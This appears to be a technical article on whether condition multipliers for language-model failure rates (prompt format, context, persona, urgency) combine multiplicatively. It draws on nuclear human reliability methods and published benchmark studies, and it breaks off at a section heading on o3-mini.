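# Interactions among prompt format, context and tool conditions in language model error rates

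## What a failure-rate multiplier is and what it assumes

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. People use language models to answer questions, write code and, with tools such as a search engine, carry out tasks of many steps. A model's failure rate is the number of failed attempts on a defined set of tasks divided by the total number of attempts. If each attempt is simply right or wrong, the failure rate is one minus the accuracy. The rate depends on both the model and the set of tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly defines failure probability as the chance of failing on the next task drawn from a stated distribution of tasks.

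The failure rate also depends on things that have little to do with the task. The same question can be written as a numbered list or as a paragraph, by itself or after fifty pages of other text, with no tools available or with forty. A *condition* is a feature like these that can vary while the task stays the same. The *condition multiplier* is the failure rate under the condition divided by the failure rate at baseline. If a model fails 2% of the time with a short prompt (the baseline) and 6% with a long one, the multiplier for the long prompt is 3.

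With one baseline failure rate and a table of a dozen multipliers, risk analysts could estimate the failure rate of a deployment that nobody has tested. This idea has a long history in nuclear safety, and people who work on the reliability of AI agents have started to look to that field. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on nuclear risk assessment and other fields, and counts the effect of changed operating conditions as part of reliability.

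### The scheme in human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely a person is to get a task wrong, usually as input to a larger accident model. Circumstances that raise or lower the chance of error, such as stress or time pressure, are called *performance-shaping factors*. SPAR-H, which US nuclear regulators and plants use widely, is a method that takes this approach in its simplest form.

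The analyst first decides whether the task is diagnosis (working out what is going on) or action (such as pressing a button). Diagnosis has a nominal error probability of 1 in 100 and action 1 in 1,000. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating carries a multiplier. *Neural Network Based Human Reliability Analysis Method in Production Systems* (Jamshidi and Sadeghi, 2021) reproduces a table in which the multiplier for available time is 10 for barely adequate time, 1 for nominal time, 0.1 for extra time and 0.01 for expansive time. If time is inadequate, failure is certain regardless of the other factors. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) gives the final probability as the nominal probability times all the multipliers. A diagnosis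 with barely adequate time and a multiplier of 5 for complexity has an error probability of 1% × 10 × 5 = 50%.

Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced many of the multipliers to an older handbook of error rates known as THERP, but others had no such source. In the first version of the method, from 1995, an operator unfit for duty got a multiplier of 25 because the developers had little evidence and wanted to err on the safe side. Poor crew dynamics got 10 because the developers thought they resembled poor training or missing procedures. The multipliers below 1, for circumstances that reduce errors, came from expert judgment. Boring and Blackman also repeat a warning from the method's documentation that the underlying data may not behave multiplicatively and that the factors may not act separately from one another.

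Analysts seem to multiply the effects of different factors mostly out of habit. For *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (2023), Baweja, Coles and colleagues interviewed eight developers and researchers of such methods for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The interviewees generally granted that they had no strong mathematical reason for multiplying. The field had always done it that way, and multiplying tends to give higher, and so more cautious, numbers than adding. All but one thought that the factors affect one another, but they left this out to keep the methods simple.

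For a language model the scheme would look like this:

failure rate = baseline rate × format factor × context factor × tool factor

Context here means the text that the model receives along with the question. Baweja and colleagues recommend experiments that vary three factors at a time, but report finding no such systematic work on people, so an analyst of control rooms has to guess how factors combine. With a language model, an experimenter can measure this by setting the conditions at will and running the same task hundreds of times in each combination.

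*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* assumes that tasks are independent, so it excludes long-context and agentic workflows, where the outcome of one task can influence the next through memory or tool use. Counting a whole multi-step job as one attempt partly avoids this problem, but the tool factor then describes only how often the whole job fails, without showing how often individual steps fail.

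### Two conditions at once

In an invented example, a model answers questions about a document and fails 2% of the time at baseline. It fails 6% of the time with a long context, and 4% of the time with a short context that contains *distractors*, meaning text that does not help to answer the question. How often does it fail when a long context contains distractors?

| | Short context | Long context |
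|---|---|---|
| **No distractors** | 2% | 6% |
| **Distractors** | 4% | ? |

An experiment that runs combinations of conditions like this is called a *factorial experiment*, or a *full factorial experiment* if it runs every combination. Each combination is a *cell*, so this experiment has four cells.

One guess is that the effects add. Long context raises the 2% baseline failure rate by 4 percentage points and distractors raise it by 2, so the rate with both should be 2 + 4 + 2 = 8%. Another guess is that they multiply. Long context triples the baseline and distractors double it, which should give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12%. The three known cells give no reason to prefer either guess.

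Now suppose the experimenter runs the fourth cell, with enough attempts that the result is not noise, and observes a 20% failure rate. The two conditions together are worse than either guess. Long context multiplies failures by 3 when there are no distractors and by 5 when there are. Distractors multiply failures by 2 in a short context and by about 3.3 in a long one. The table can therefore no longer list a single multiplier for long context. The *interaction* is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not predict. Here it is 12 percentage points for someone who expected 8%, or a further factor of 1.67 for someone who expected 12%.

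The *main effect* of a condition is its effect averaged over the settings of the other conditions. Long context raises the failure rate by 4 percentage points without distractors (from 2% to 6%) and by 16 points with them (from 4% to 20%), so its main effect is 10 points, which differs from the effect in both rows of the table. If an experimenter publishes only main effects, readers therefore can't detect an interaction, even a large one.

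Double counting is easy to confuse with interaction. Whaley and colleagues warn that, because a complex task takes longer, an analyst may mark the operator down for both complexity and lack of time when only one difficulty is present. Double counting arises because the factors *occur* together, regardless of how their effects combine. The same problem can arise with language models, since the descriptions of forty tools also make the context longer. A factorial experiment can avoid it by padding the context of the runs without tools to the same length.

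### Interaction depends on the scale

The guess of 8% comes from adding percentage points, and the guess of 12% comes from multiplying ratios of failure rates. A third scale, which matters for what follows, is the *odds* of failure, or the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding. A failure rate of 2% has odds of 2/98, or about 0.020. In the example, long context multiplies the odds by 3.13 and distractors multiply them by 2.04. Multiplying the baseline odds by both gives 0.130, which is a failure rate of 11.5%.

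Whether the conditions interact depends on which of these the analyst expected. The table shows the interaction for three possible results in the fourth cell.

| Expectation | Predicted rate | If 10% observed | If 12% observed | If 20% observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add percentage points | 8% | +2 points | +4 points | +12 points |
| Multiply failure rates | 12% | × 0.83 | none | × 1.67 |
| Multiply odds | 11.5% | × 0.85 | × 1.05 | × 1.92 |

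If the observed failure rate is 10%, the same four numbers show the conditions making each other worse on the first scale and weakening each other's effects on the other two. A claim that conditions interact therefore needs to specify the scale. An observed rate of 20% is a more robust finding because it exceeds the prediction on all three scales.

The multipliers in this field are ratios of failure rates, but papers usually report accuracy, and ratios of accuracies give a different result. In the example, they predict 98% × (94/98) × (96/98), or about 92.1% accuracy, which is a 7.9% failure rate. This is almost exactly the additive prediction and well below the 12% that ratios of failure rates give.

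SPAR-H itself turns out to use two scales. The plain product can exceed 1, which is no good for a probability. A diagnosis with a factor of 10 for time, 5 for stress and 5 for complexity comes out at 250%. For such cases Whaley and colleagues give an adjusted formula. With N for the nominal probability and F for the product of the factors, it is

p = NF / (N(F − 1) + 1)

and the example drops to about 72%. The formula looks like a patch, but it has a simple meaning. Work out the chance of success, then divide:

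1 − p = (1 − N) / (N(F − 1) + 1)

p / (1 − p) = F × N / (1 − N)

The denominators cancel, so the odds of failure equal F times the nominal odds. The adjusted formula therefore multiplies odds, while the plain one multiplies probabilities. The results are close when NF is small (for N = 2% and F = 6, the plain formula gives 12% and the adjusted one 10.9%), but the gap widens as NF grows. For N = 1% and F = 50, the same table of multipliers gives 50% with the plain formula and 34% with the adjusted one.

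IDHEAS-ECA, a newer tool of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses a two-part formula that Baweja and colleagues set out. Some factors fix a base probability, and the rest are weights that modify it. Instead of multiplying the weights together, the analyst subtracts 1 from each, adds up the results, adds 1, and multiplies the base probability by the total. In the invented example, weights of 3 and 2 give a combined weight of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and a probability of 8%, which matches the additive prediction.

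The success likelihood index methodology, an older method, is also multiplicative on the scale of failure rates, although Baweja and colleagues describe it as the exception that combines factors additively. Its analysts add up weighted ratings, but the sum sets the logarithm of the error probability, so each added term multiplies the probability itself.

The evidence on whether such effects add or multiply in people is thin and leans toward adding. The studies that Baweja and colleagues reviewed, on combinations such as heat and noise, gave somewhat mixed results but very rarely showed more than an additive effect. Baweja and colleagues note that many of the studies looked at only one or two factors and had a different purpose. Still, if the pattern is right, it counts against multiplying the factors together, as SPAR-H does. When effects add, the multiplier for one condition depends on whether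 the other is present. If the fourth cell of the example were exactly 8%, for instance, long context would have a multiplier of 3 without distractors and 2 with them.

### Crossover interactions

Some interactions disappear when the analyst picks a better scale. If the fourth cell is 12%, there is an interaction in percentage points but none in ratios, so it makes sense to work in ratios. For any single 2×2 table in which each condition raises the failure rate in both settings of the other, some change of scale removes the interaction, even in the 20% case. But a scale chosen to fit four numbers has not yet been tested, and it is useful only if it also works on the next table.

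Other interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the failure rates. Suppose that asking for answers in a structured format cuts failures from 10% to 5% when the context is short, but raises them from 20% to 30% when it is long. This is a *crossover interaction*, in which a condition helps in one setting and hurts in another. The format helps with short contexts and hurts with long ones whether the effect is measured in percentage points, ratios or odds. The multiplier is 0.5 for short contexts and 1.5 for long ones, so averaging the two gives 1.0, which would wrongly suggest that format makes no difference.

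A crossover interaction is more damaging to a table of multipliers than an ordinary interaction, which only makes the estimate too high or too low. With a crossover, the table gets the direction of the effect wrong, so an engineer who follows it may pick the worse format.

### Floor and ceiling

Failure rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so conditions have little room to show an effect near those limits. In terms of accuracy, the range where the model fails nearly every time is called the *floor*, and the range where it nearly always succeeds is called the *ceiling*.

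If a model already fails 90% of the time, its failure rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points, so no new condition can have a multiplier above 1.11. Two harmful conditions that each push the failure rate to 90% may therefore seem to weaken each other when combined, only because the rate can't exceed 100%. Baweja and colleagues describe a simulation of the same problem in IDHEAS-ECA, where the share of scenarios with a calculated probability above 1 ranged from about 1% to nearly 50%, depending on the type of cognitive failure.

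The opposite difficulty arises when the baseline failure rate is close to zero. A helpful condition can't remove more failures than there are, and if the baseline has none, calculating the multiplier requires dividing by zero. With one failure in a thousand attempts, a second failure doubles the rate. SPAR-H has a related problem because its favorable multipliers can make an estimate arbitrarily low. Whaley and colleagues suggest a lower bound of 1 in 100,000 for a single error. They argue that below that, events the method ignores, such as the operator having a heart attack, would contribute as much as the errors it models.

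Multiplying the odds of failure, unlike multiplying the failure rate, can never give a probability above 100%. But a constant multiplier on the odds still produces different failure-rate multipliers when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose long context multiplies the odds of failure by 3.13 on every task. A 2% baseline failure rate then rises to about 6%, a multiplier of about 3. A 50% baseline rises to about 76%, a multiplier of 1.5, and an 80% baseline rises to about 93%, a multiplier of under 1.2. A failure-rate multiplier is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline it came from.

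### Three requirements

A multiplier is *separable* if an analyst can measure it once and use it elsewhere. This requires its value to stay the same across tasks, models and model versions, and whatever the other conditions are. The same requirements apply to odds ratios if the analyst prefers to multiply odds. These requirements are the tests to apply to each experiment on language models.

The first requirement is that the conditions do not interact on the ratio scale. Only an experiment that runs the conditions together can check this, because measuring each one separately against the baseline fills in three cells of the 2×2 table, and the fourth, where both conditions apply, has to be assumed.

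The second assumption is that a multiplier measured on, say, trivia questions also holds for tax forms. Jamshidi and Sadeghi object to SPAR-H on roughly these grounds: its weights ignore the kind of system and the environment, and errors in the separate factors multiply into a large error in the total. They scored fifteen jobs in a lathe workshop with three workers on the eight SPAR-H factors, had each job done at least 100 times, and counted the failures. The products of the eight multipliers (computed from their table, not stated by them) run from 0.025 to 375,000, while the measured failure rates run from about 3% to about 20%. The jobs with the lowest and highest products did have the lowest and highest failure rates, so the factors carry some information about order, but the products greatly exaggerate the differences between jobs. For the worst job, SPAR-H's adjusted formula with the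 nominal probability for actions gives a failure rate of 99.7% (also computed), against an observed 20%. This is one small workshop, and the multipliers came from nuclear control rooms. Fifteen jobs are also too few to tell whether the individual multipliers were wrong for lathe work or whether the factors' effects don't multiply.

The third requirement is rarely a problem when the operators are people. Boring and Blackman note that SPAR-H kept the same nominal error probabilities in its 1995, 1999 and 2005 versions, and nobody had reason to think that human operators had changed much in ten years. A developer can replace a language model within months, sometimes under the same product name. If the multipliers change too, a table measured on the old version will be wrong for the new one.

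A multiplier that fails one requirement can still be useful. If it holds across tasks and other conditions but only for one version of one model, analysts can use it for that version but have to measure it again at the next release. A multiplier that depends on the other conditions is harder to correct, because measuring it again in isolation will not help. The analyst has to run the combination of conditions that the deployment will use.

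## Prompt and answer format on multiple-choice tests

An experiment that treats prompt format as a factor would have to include changes as small as deleting a colon. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the spacing, separators, capitalization and list numbering of prompts on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Across the models they tested, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 accuracy points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. On a task about stereotypes, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, the result reversed by at least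 2 points in a second format about 14% of the time.

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) compared plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), a study of prompts for coding tasks, the 2024 paper found that no format was best in every case and that format affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten tasks and found them less sensitive to prompt format than smaller models. The gap between the best and worst format averaged 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 and 19.0 for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On some individual tasks, the two large models still had gaps of 8 to 10 points. If the formats lie evenly around the median, the worst format produces about 1.1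 times as many failures as the best for GPT-4.1, 1.2 times for DeepSeek V3 and 1.6 times for Qwen 2.5 7B (computed from the averages). Asking in several formats and taking the majority answer cut the gap to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3.

Studies disagree on whether size itself makes a model less sensitive to prompt changes. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, found that neither more parameters nor training to follow instructions reliably reduced sensitivity, whereas a single worked example in the prompt nearly always did. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models and found that size, instruction training and worked examples all helped. The interactions they studied are between words in the input, not between conditions. Neither group measured failure rates.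 Chatterjee and colleagues measured how much the likelihood of a response shifts when the prompt changes, and Qin and colleagues measured how much the contributions of word combinations shift. Both quantities can change while the answer stays the same, so neither can be converted into a multiplier on the failure rate.

### Separate features of a format

A prompt format combines several features, and their effects on accuracy don't seem to be separate. Sclar and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B with 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks to test how well a single feature predicts accuracy. Accuracy differed clearly with the separator after a label (such as a colon or a line break) on 22% of the tasks, and with capitalization on none. Yet in one particular format, changing the labels from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61% to 71%.

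They also looked at chains of two small changes. Accuracy moved in the same direction at both steps about 33% of the time, as would be expected if the three accuracies were unrelated. If each feature had a fixed effect of its own, two changes to different features should agree in direction about half the time. Interactions between features would explain the shortfall, but noise might too, since each accuracy came from only 250 questions and many of the effects were small.

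*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) has a cleaner example in its accuracies for 30 delimiter characters. In one table, the question mark gives 65%, while the other 29 characters give between 79% and 81.5%. In another, the question mark is third best of the 30, so no single multiplier for the question mark could fit both tables.

### Twelve models in 26 configurations

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on the same 3,679 four-option questions, drawn from four standard tests. Each model answered them under 26 configurations of the harness, which is the way an evaluator presents a question and reads the answer. Twenty-four of the configurations cross four prompt templates with six orders of the answer options in a full factorial design. The templates label the options "A.", "(A)", "1." or "A)" and also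 differ slightly in wording. In these 24 configurations, the model writes an answer and a program looks for the letter or digit. In the other two, the prompt doesn't show the options, and the program picks the option text that the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The baseline is the "A." template with the options in their original order.

Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, scored 88.6% in its best configuration and 30.6% in its worst, a sixfold rise in failures (computed). Four models came first in at least one configuration:

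| Model | Configurations won | Median lead, in questions | Smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 181.5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8 | 98.5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Parupudi grants that the last two wins could have gone either way. Mixtral also loses its win if the evaluator leaves out TruthfulQA, one of the four tests. The result for the other two models is solid. Gemma won all twelve configurations with "A." or "(A)" labels, by at least 158 questions, and Qwen won all six with digits, by at least 91. With the "A)" template, the lead switched between them as the option order changed, but it was always under one percentage point, and a different sample of questions could easily reverse it.

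This is a crossover interaction between model and template, because Gemma fails less often than Qwen with letters but more often with digits. However, some rankings are more stable. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models with 100 templates on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template.

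Parupudi lists the accuracies of the winner and runner-up in each configuration, which is enough to compute some multipliers. With the options in their original order:

| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline failure rate ("A." labels) | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Multiplier for the "A)" template | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Multiplier for digit labels | at least 3.3 | 1.9 |

(Gemma was not in the top two with digit labels, so the runner-up's score gives only a lower bound on Gemma's failures.) The same template change hurts one model much more than the other, so these multipliers can't be applied from one model to another.

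They hold up better across option orders. For Gemma, switching from "A." to "(A)" multiplies failures by 1.46 to 1.54 in all six orders (also computed). But this is a weak test of whether the effects multiply, because option order barely changes Gemma's failure rate, which ranges from 11.4% to 12.7% with "A." labels. When one condition has almost no effect, adding and multiplying predict almost the same number.

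Individual answers vary more with option order than total accuracy does. Gemma gets 88.0% of the questions right at baseline but only 80.3% right in all six orders. So about 8% of the questions go from right to wrong in at least one other order, while enough others go from wrong to right to keep the total nearly constant. The direction of the effect can also differ between models. On TruthfulQA, ten of the twelve models did worse when the correct option came first than when it came last, but Llama 3.2 3B did 19 points better.

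### Written answers and likelihoods

Of the three things that Parupudi varied, the scoring method changed the most answers. Averaged over the models, baseline accuracy is about 75% (computed). The share of questions that a model gets right under every option order is 60%, under every template 40%, and under all three scoring configurations (the baseline and the two likelihood prompts) 31%. The effect again depends on the model. Switching from the baseline to the simpler likelihood prompt multiplies Llama 3.3 70B's failures by 2.3 and Mixtral 8x7B's by only 1.05 (computed), and both models then have about 61% accuracy.

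Switching to likelihood prompts probably doesn't count as a change of format. A condition is supposed to leave the task the same, but these prompts omit the options, so the model can't compare them. A question like "Which of the following is a mammal?" makes little sense without the list. Parupudi accepts that a reader who considers likelihood scoring illegitimate for chat models would drop the two configurations that use it and see a smaller effect.

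When the model writes out its answer, it may use at most eight tokens (words or pieces of words), and the program marks the output wrong if it finds no suitable letter or digit. A model that would have answered correctly therefore fails if it begins with a preamble. The baseline prompt tells the model to answer with the letter only, while the "(A)" and "A)" prompts don't, so some of the apparent effect of the template may come from answers that the program couldn't read. Parupudi recorded how often this happened but left separating unreadable answers from wrong ones to future work. If a deployment reads answers automatically, an unreadable answer is a real failure and belongs in the error rate. But a more tolerant program would remove that failure, which would change the multiplier without any change in the model.

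Seleznyov and colleagues give better evidence that format and scoring interact. They tested eight small open models on a range of formats, scoring each model both by its written answers and by the likelihood it assigned to each answer option. For all eight models, accuracy varied more across formats with written answers than with likelihoods, but the size of the gap differed greatly between models. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with likelihoods. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 5.5 and 3 (all four figures are half the published ones, which are two standard deviations). Measuring format effects with likelihoods would therefore badly underestimate them for a chatbot that runs on Gemma 2 9B.

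### Fragile and stable questions

A question is *stable* for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, and *fragile* otherwise. (Parupudi's terms are "robust" and "config-fragile".) This standard is strict, since a single deviation makes a question fragile. On average, 85% of the questions are fragile for a given model.

Parupudi then compared each model with the next one down in the baseline ranking, using only the questions that were stable for both, which numbered between 72 and 336 per pair. Gemma 4 31B leads Llama 3.3 70B by 176 questions overall, but by only one on the 75 questions that both answer stably. Of the eleven pairs, five had identical results on the stable questions, four differed on one question, and two differed on some questions but had equal scores. Parupudi concludes that the stable questions do not determine the order of neighboring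 models.

That is right, but the same tie can appear when one model is clearly better. Suppose 100 questions are arranged from easiest to hardest. Model A gets the easiest 60 to 90 right, depending on the configuration, and model B always gets ten fewer, the easiest 50 to 80. Both models always get the easiest 50 right and the hardest 10 wrong. These 60 are the only questions that are stable for both models, and the models tie on them.

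Parupudi anticipates part of this objection, that fragile questions might just be hard ones, and gives two replies. Questions that a model always gets wrong count as stable, so they aren't in the fragile group. Fragility is also correlated (at 0.28) with discrimination, which is how well a question separates strong models from weak ones. But both things are true in the example with A and B as well, where the questions that the models always get wrong are stable, and the questions of middling difficulty flip and separate the models. The reversals are stronger evidence that rankings depend on configuration. Llama 3.3 70B beats Gemma 4 31B in 8 of the 26 configurations, and the number of reversals among the eleven pairs ranges from 0 to 21.

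### The mix of questions

Fragile questions matter for multipliers even if they settle little about rankings. If a format changes the answers to only some questions, its average effect depends on how many of those a test contains. Suppose that a new format raises the failure rate on fragile questions from 20% to 60%, while the model always gets easy questions right and hopeless ones wrong. Here are two invented tests of 100 questions:

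| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 70 | 60 |
| Fragile questions | 25 | 10 |
| Hopeless questions | 5 | 30 |
| Failures with the old format | 5 + 5 = 10 | 30 + 2 = 32 |
| Failures with the new format | 5 + 15 = 20 | 30 + 6 = 36 |
| Multiplier | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The format change has exactly the same effect on each kind of question in both tests, but it multiplies the overall error rate by 2.0 in one and 1.1 in the other. The odds ratios also differ, at 2.25 and 1.20. These differences come from the hopeless questions, which add the same number of failures before and after the change. Without them, the error rate would triple on both tests.

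An analyst could in principle measure the effect of format on each kind of question and reweight the results for a new mix of questions. But fragility depends on the combination of question, model and list of configurations, so nobody can tell in advance which questions in a new deployment will be fragile. Subject and task type are easier to identify beforehand, and format effects differ across both.

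Maia Polo and colleagues found that the choice among 100 templates made little difference to a model's average over all 57 MMLU subjects. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points. Some of that gap is probably chance, because a subject has only about 250 questions on average (computed) and the gap compares the extremes of 100 templates. But the best templates in one subject were often not the best in another. On a scale where 1 means every subject ranks the templates identically, the most consistent model scored 0.45. A format multiplier calculated from the whole test could therefore be near 1 but quite inaccurate for a product that answers questions in one subject, such as law.

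The effect of prompt format also depends on the type of task. Chatterjee and colleagues found that on MMLU, changing the template affected all eight models they tested more than paraphrasing the question did. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the larger effect for seven of the eight. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the study's sensitivity index for template changes was 1.05 on MMLU and 0.15 on open-ended requests, while the index for paraphrases was 0.13 on MMLU and 0.41 on open-ended requests. Format effects measured on multiple-choice questions are therefore a poor guide to format effects on open-ended tasks.

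## Output format, persona and urgency in code generation

Code generation is an open-ended task, but a program can score the results by running the code against tests. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) used a full factorial design to test three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, which gave 27 combinations. They ran five OpenAI models under each combination on the 164 problems of HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises with about 764 tests each, for a total of 22,140 evaluations.

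The model answered freely, put its code in a JSON object, or wrapped it in XML tags. The system message was empty or gave the model the persona of a generic developer or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience. The request had no urgency framing, a moderate framing that asked for thoroughness and accuracy, or an extreme one that described a production outage and threatened the loss of a job. The baseline cell had no required format, persona or urgency framing. Each model answered each problem once per cell. Four of the models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from the output, and the fifth, o3-mini, allows only a temperature of 1.

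### The additive prediction

Jadhav and colleagues predict the accuracy of a triple combination by adding up what each condition does on its own:

predicted = baseline + (format alone − baseline) + (persona alone − baseline) + (urgency alone − baseline)

The residual is the observed accuracy minus this prediction, so a negative residual means more failures than expected. They call the three differences main effects, but each is measured only against the baseline. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) calls such differences "separate effects".

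Eight cells combine a format, a persona and an urgent framing. Their mean residual was −7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, −4.2 for GPT-4o, +1.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and +1.3 for GPT-4.1. Jadhav and colleagues call a combination super-additive if its residual is below −2 points. All eight were super-additive for GPT-4o-mini, five for GPT-4o, none for GPT-4.1-mini and two for GPT-4.1.

The negative residuals, which the paper describes as degradation, mean that the triple combinations do worse than predicted because the improvements fail to add up. The term is easy to misread, since the combinations hardly ever do worse than the baseline. GPT-4o-mini solves 121 problems at baseline and between 120 and 139 with a triple combination, while GPT-4o solves 130 at baseline and between 130 and 144 with a triple combination (all counts computed from the published percentages). Across the 27 cells, GPT-4o-mini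 gets its best score from XML with the expert persona and extreme urgency, and its worst from the generic persona alone.

### The worst cell as failure rates

The largest residual, −12.2 points, is for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. Converting it to failure rates requires the accuracy under each condition alone. Jadhav and colleagues report two of these for GPT-4o-mini (79.3% for JSON and 82.9% for extreme urgency), and the rest can be calculated from their predictions. For example, they predict 141 correct answers for JSON, expert persona and extreme urgency combined. JSON alone gives 130 correct answers and extreme urgency alone gives 136, so the expert persona alone must give 141 − 130 − 136 + 2 × 121 = 117. The same calculation gives 135 for moderate urgency alone.

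| GPT-4o-mini (computed) | Failures out of 164 | Failure rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43 | 26.2% | 1 |
| JSON alone | 34 | 20.7% | 0.79 |
| Expert persona alone | 47 | 28.7% | 1.09 |
| Moderate urgency alone | 29 | 17.7% | 0.67 |
| All three together | 44 | 26.8% | 1.02 |

Multiplying the baseline by the three separate multipliers gives a predicted failure rate of 15.3%. Multiplying odds gives 15.2%, and adding percentage points gives 14.6%. All three predictions are well below the observed rate of 26.8%, which is about 1.8 times the rate predicted from the multipliers. Based on the separate multipliers, the combined prompt should have removed more than 40% of the failures, but it removed none.

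The choice of scale matters more for GPT-4o. With XML, the expert persona and moderate urgency, adding points predicts a failure rate of 5.5%, while multiplying ratios predicts about 8% (computed). GPT-4o actually fails 12.2% of the time, so multiplying instead of adding removes roughly 40% of the gap between the predicted and actual rates. The additive prediction also implies 94.5% accuracy, which is well above GPT-4o's best in any of the 27 cells.

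Jadhav and colleagues conclude that JSON interacts more strongly than XML with the other two conditions in the GPT-4o family. Their results support this for GPT-4o-mini, where the average residual is −10.7 points with JSON and −4.6 with XML, but the order is reversed for GPT-4o, with averages of −1.1 and −7.3 (computed). Their advice to prefer XML still fits the data, because both models do better with XML than with JSON in every matching triple combination. But the residual is a poor basis for that advice. GPT-4o has large negative residuals with XML partly because XML alone helps it, which raises the prediction.

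### Format and urgency

Jadhav and colleagues call the residual a three-way interaction. That term normally means what remains after subtracting both the separate effects and the interactions between each pair of conditions. Their formula subtracts only the separate effects, so the residual also contains the two-way interactions of format with persona, format with urgency, and persona with urgency.

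The published averages are enough to separate these effects for GPT-4o-mini. Of the average residual of −7.6 points, the interaction of format with urgency accounts for about −10.0, format with persona for +1.3, persona with urgency for +1.0, and the true three-way interaction for about zero (computed). A 2×2 experiment on format and urgency would therefore be enough to find the problem, without testing all three conditions together.

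One possible reason is that a format instruction and an urgent framing repair some of the same failures. In the worst cell, the triple combination, adding the separate effects predicts 24 failures, but 44 were observed. On balance, JSON alone removes nine failures, moderate urgency removes fourteen, and the expert persona adds four. If the nine were all among the fourteen, JSON and urgency together would remove only fourteen, and the triple combination would fail on about 33 problems. Such overlap could therefore explain a little under half of the gap between 24 and 44.

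The rest can be explained only if JSON raises the failure rate when the other conditions are present. The averages suggest that it does. With a persona and urgency but no format instruction, GPT-4o-mini fails 19.4% of the time, and adding JSON raises this to 25.6% (computed). JSON would then multiply the failure rate by 0.79 at baseline and by 1.32 alongside the other two conditions, which is a crossover interaction. Jadhav and colleagues suspect that JSON's escape characters and braces compete with the other instructions, but their design can't test this. Both multipliers also come from differences of around ten problems.

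### How firm the residuals are

Another 164 problems of the same kind would give somewhat different accuracies in every cell. How much this matters for a residual is easier to see after rearranging the formula:

residual = observed − format alone − persona alone − urgency alone + 2 × baseline

The residual includes the baseline twice, which doubles the baseline's chance error and quadruples its contribution to the variance. If the five accuracies were independent, the standard error of the residual (the typical size of its chance error) would be about 9.5 points for the worst cell (computed), so a residual of −12.2 would be unremarkable.

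The accuracies aren't independent, because every cell uses the same problems. If the model fails a problem in all five cells, those failures cancel in the formula, so only problems whose outcome changes between cells contribute to the standard error. Jadhav and colleagues don't give the outcome of each problem, but some outcomes can be worked out from their odds ratios. Between extreme urgency alone and the worst triple combination, 22 problems went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, while 136 had the same outcome in both. If other pairs of cells agree about as closely, the standard error falls to about 6 points (also computed). The worst residual is then about two standard errors from zero, but it is also the largest of eight.

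Averaging the eight combinations adds limited precision because all eight residuals share the same baseline and reuse the same six single-condition cells. The average of −7.6 still has a standard error of about 5 points on the same assumption. The shared cells also mean that "8 of 8" is far from eight independent confirmations. If GPT-4o-mini had solved five more problems at baseline and the other cells had stayed the same, all eight residuals would have risen by 6.1 points. Three would be positive, and only four would still count as super-additive.

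Jadhav and colleagues report significance tests, but none tests a residual. They use McNemar's test, which uses only the problems whose outcome differs between two cells. For GPT-4o-mini, they compare the best single condition (extreme urgency, 136 correct) with the worst triple combination (120 correct) and get p = 0.004. These two cells differ in format, persona and level of urgency, and picking the best and worst after seeing the results makes a low p-value more likely. For GPT-4o, the pair with p below 0.001 consists of the cells with the highest and lowest accuracy in the table, out of 351 possible pairs.

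Running each problem several times would address a different source of error, which is variation between runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small Microsoft models, notes that larger models can give different outputs even at temperature 0. With one response per problem, a lucky answer in the baseline cell can't be distinguished from a reliable one.

### The low baseline of o3-mini

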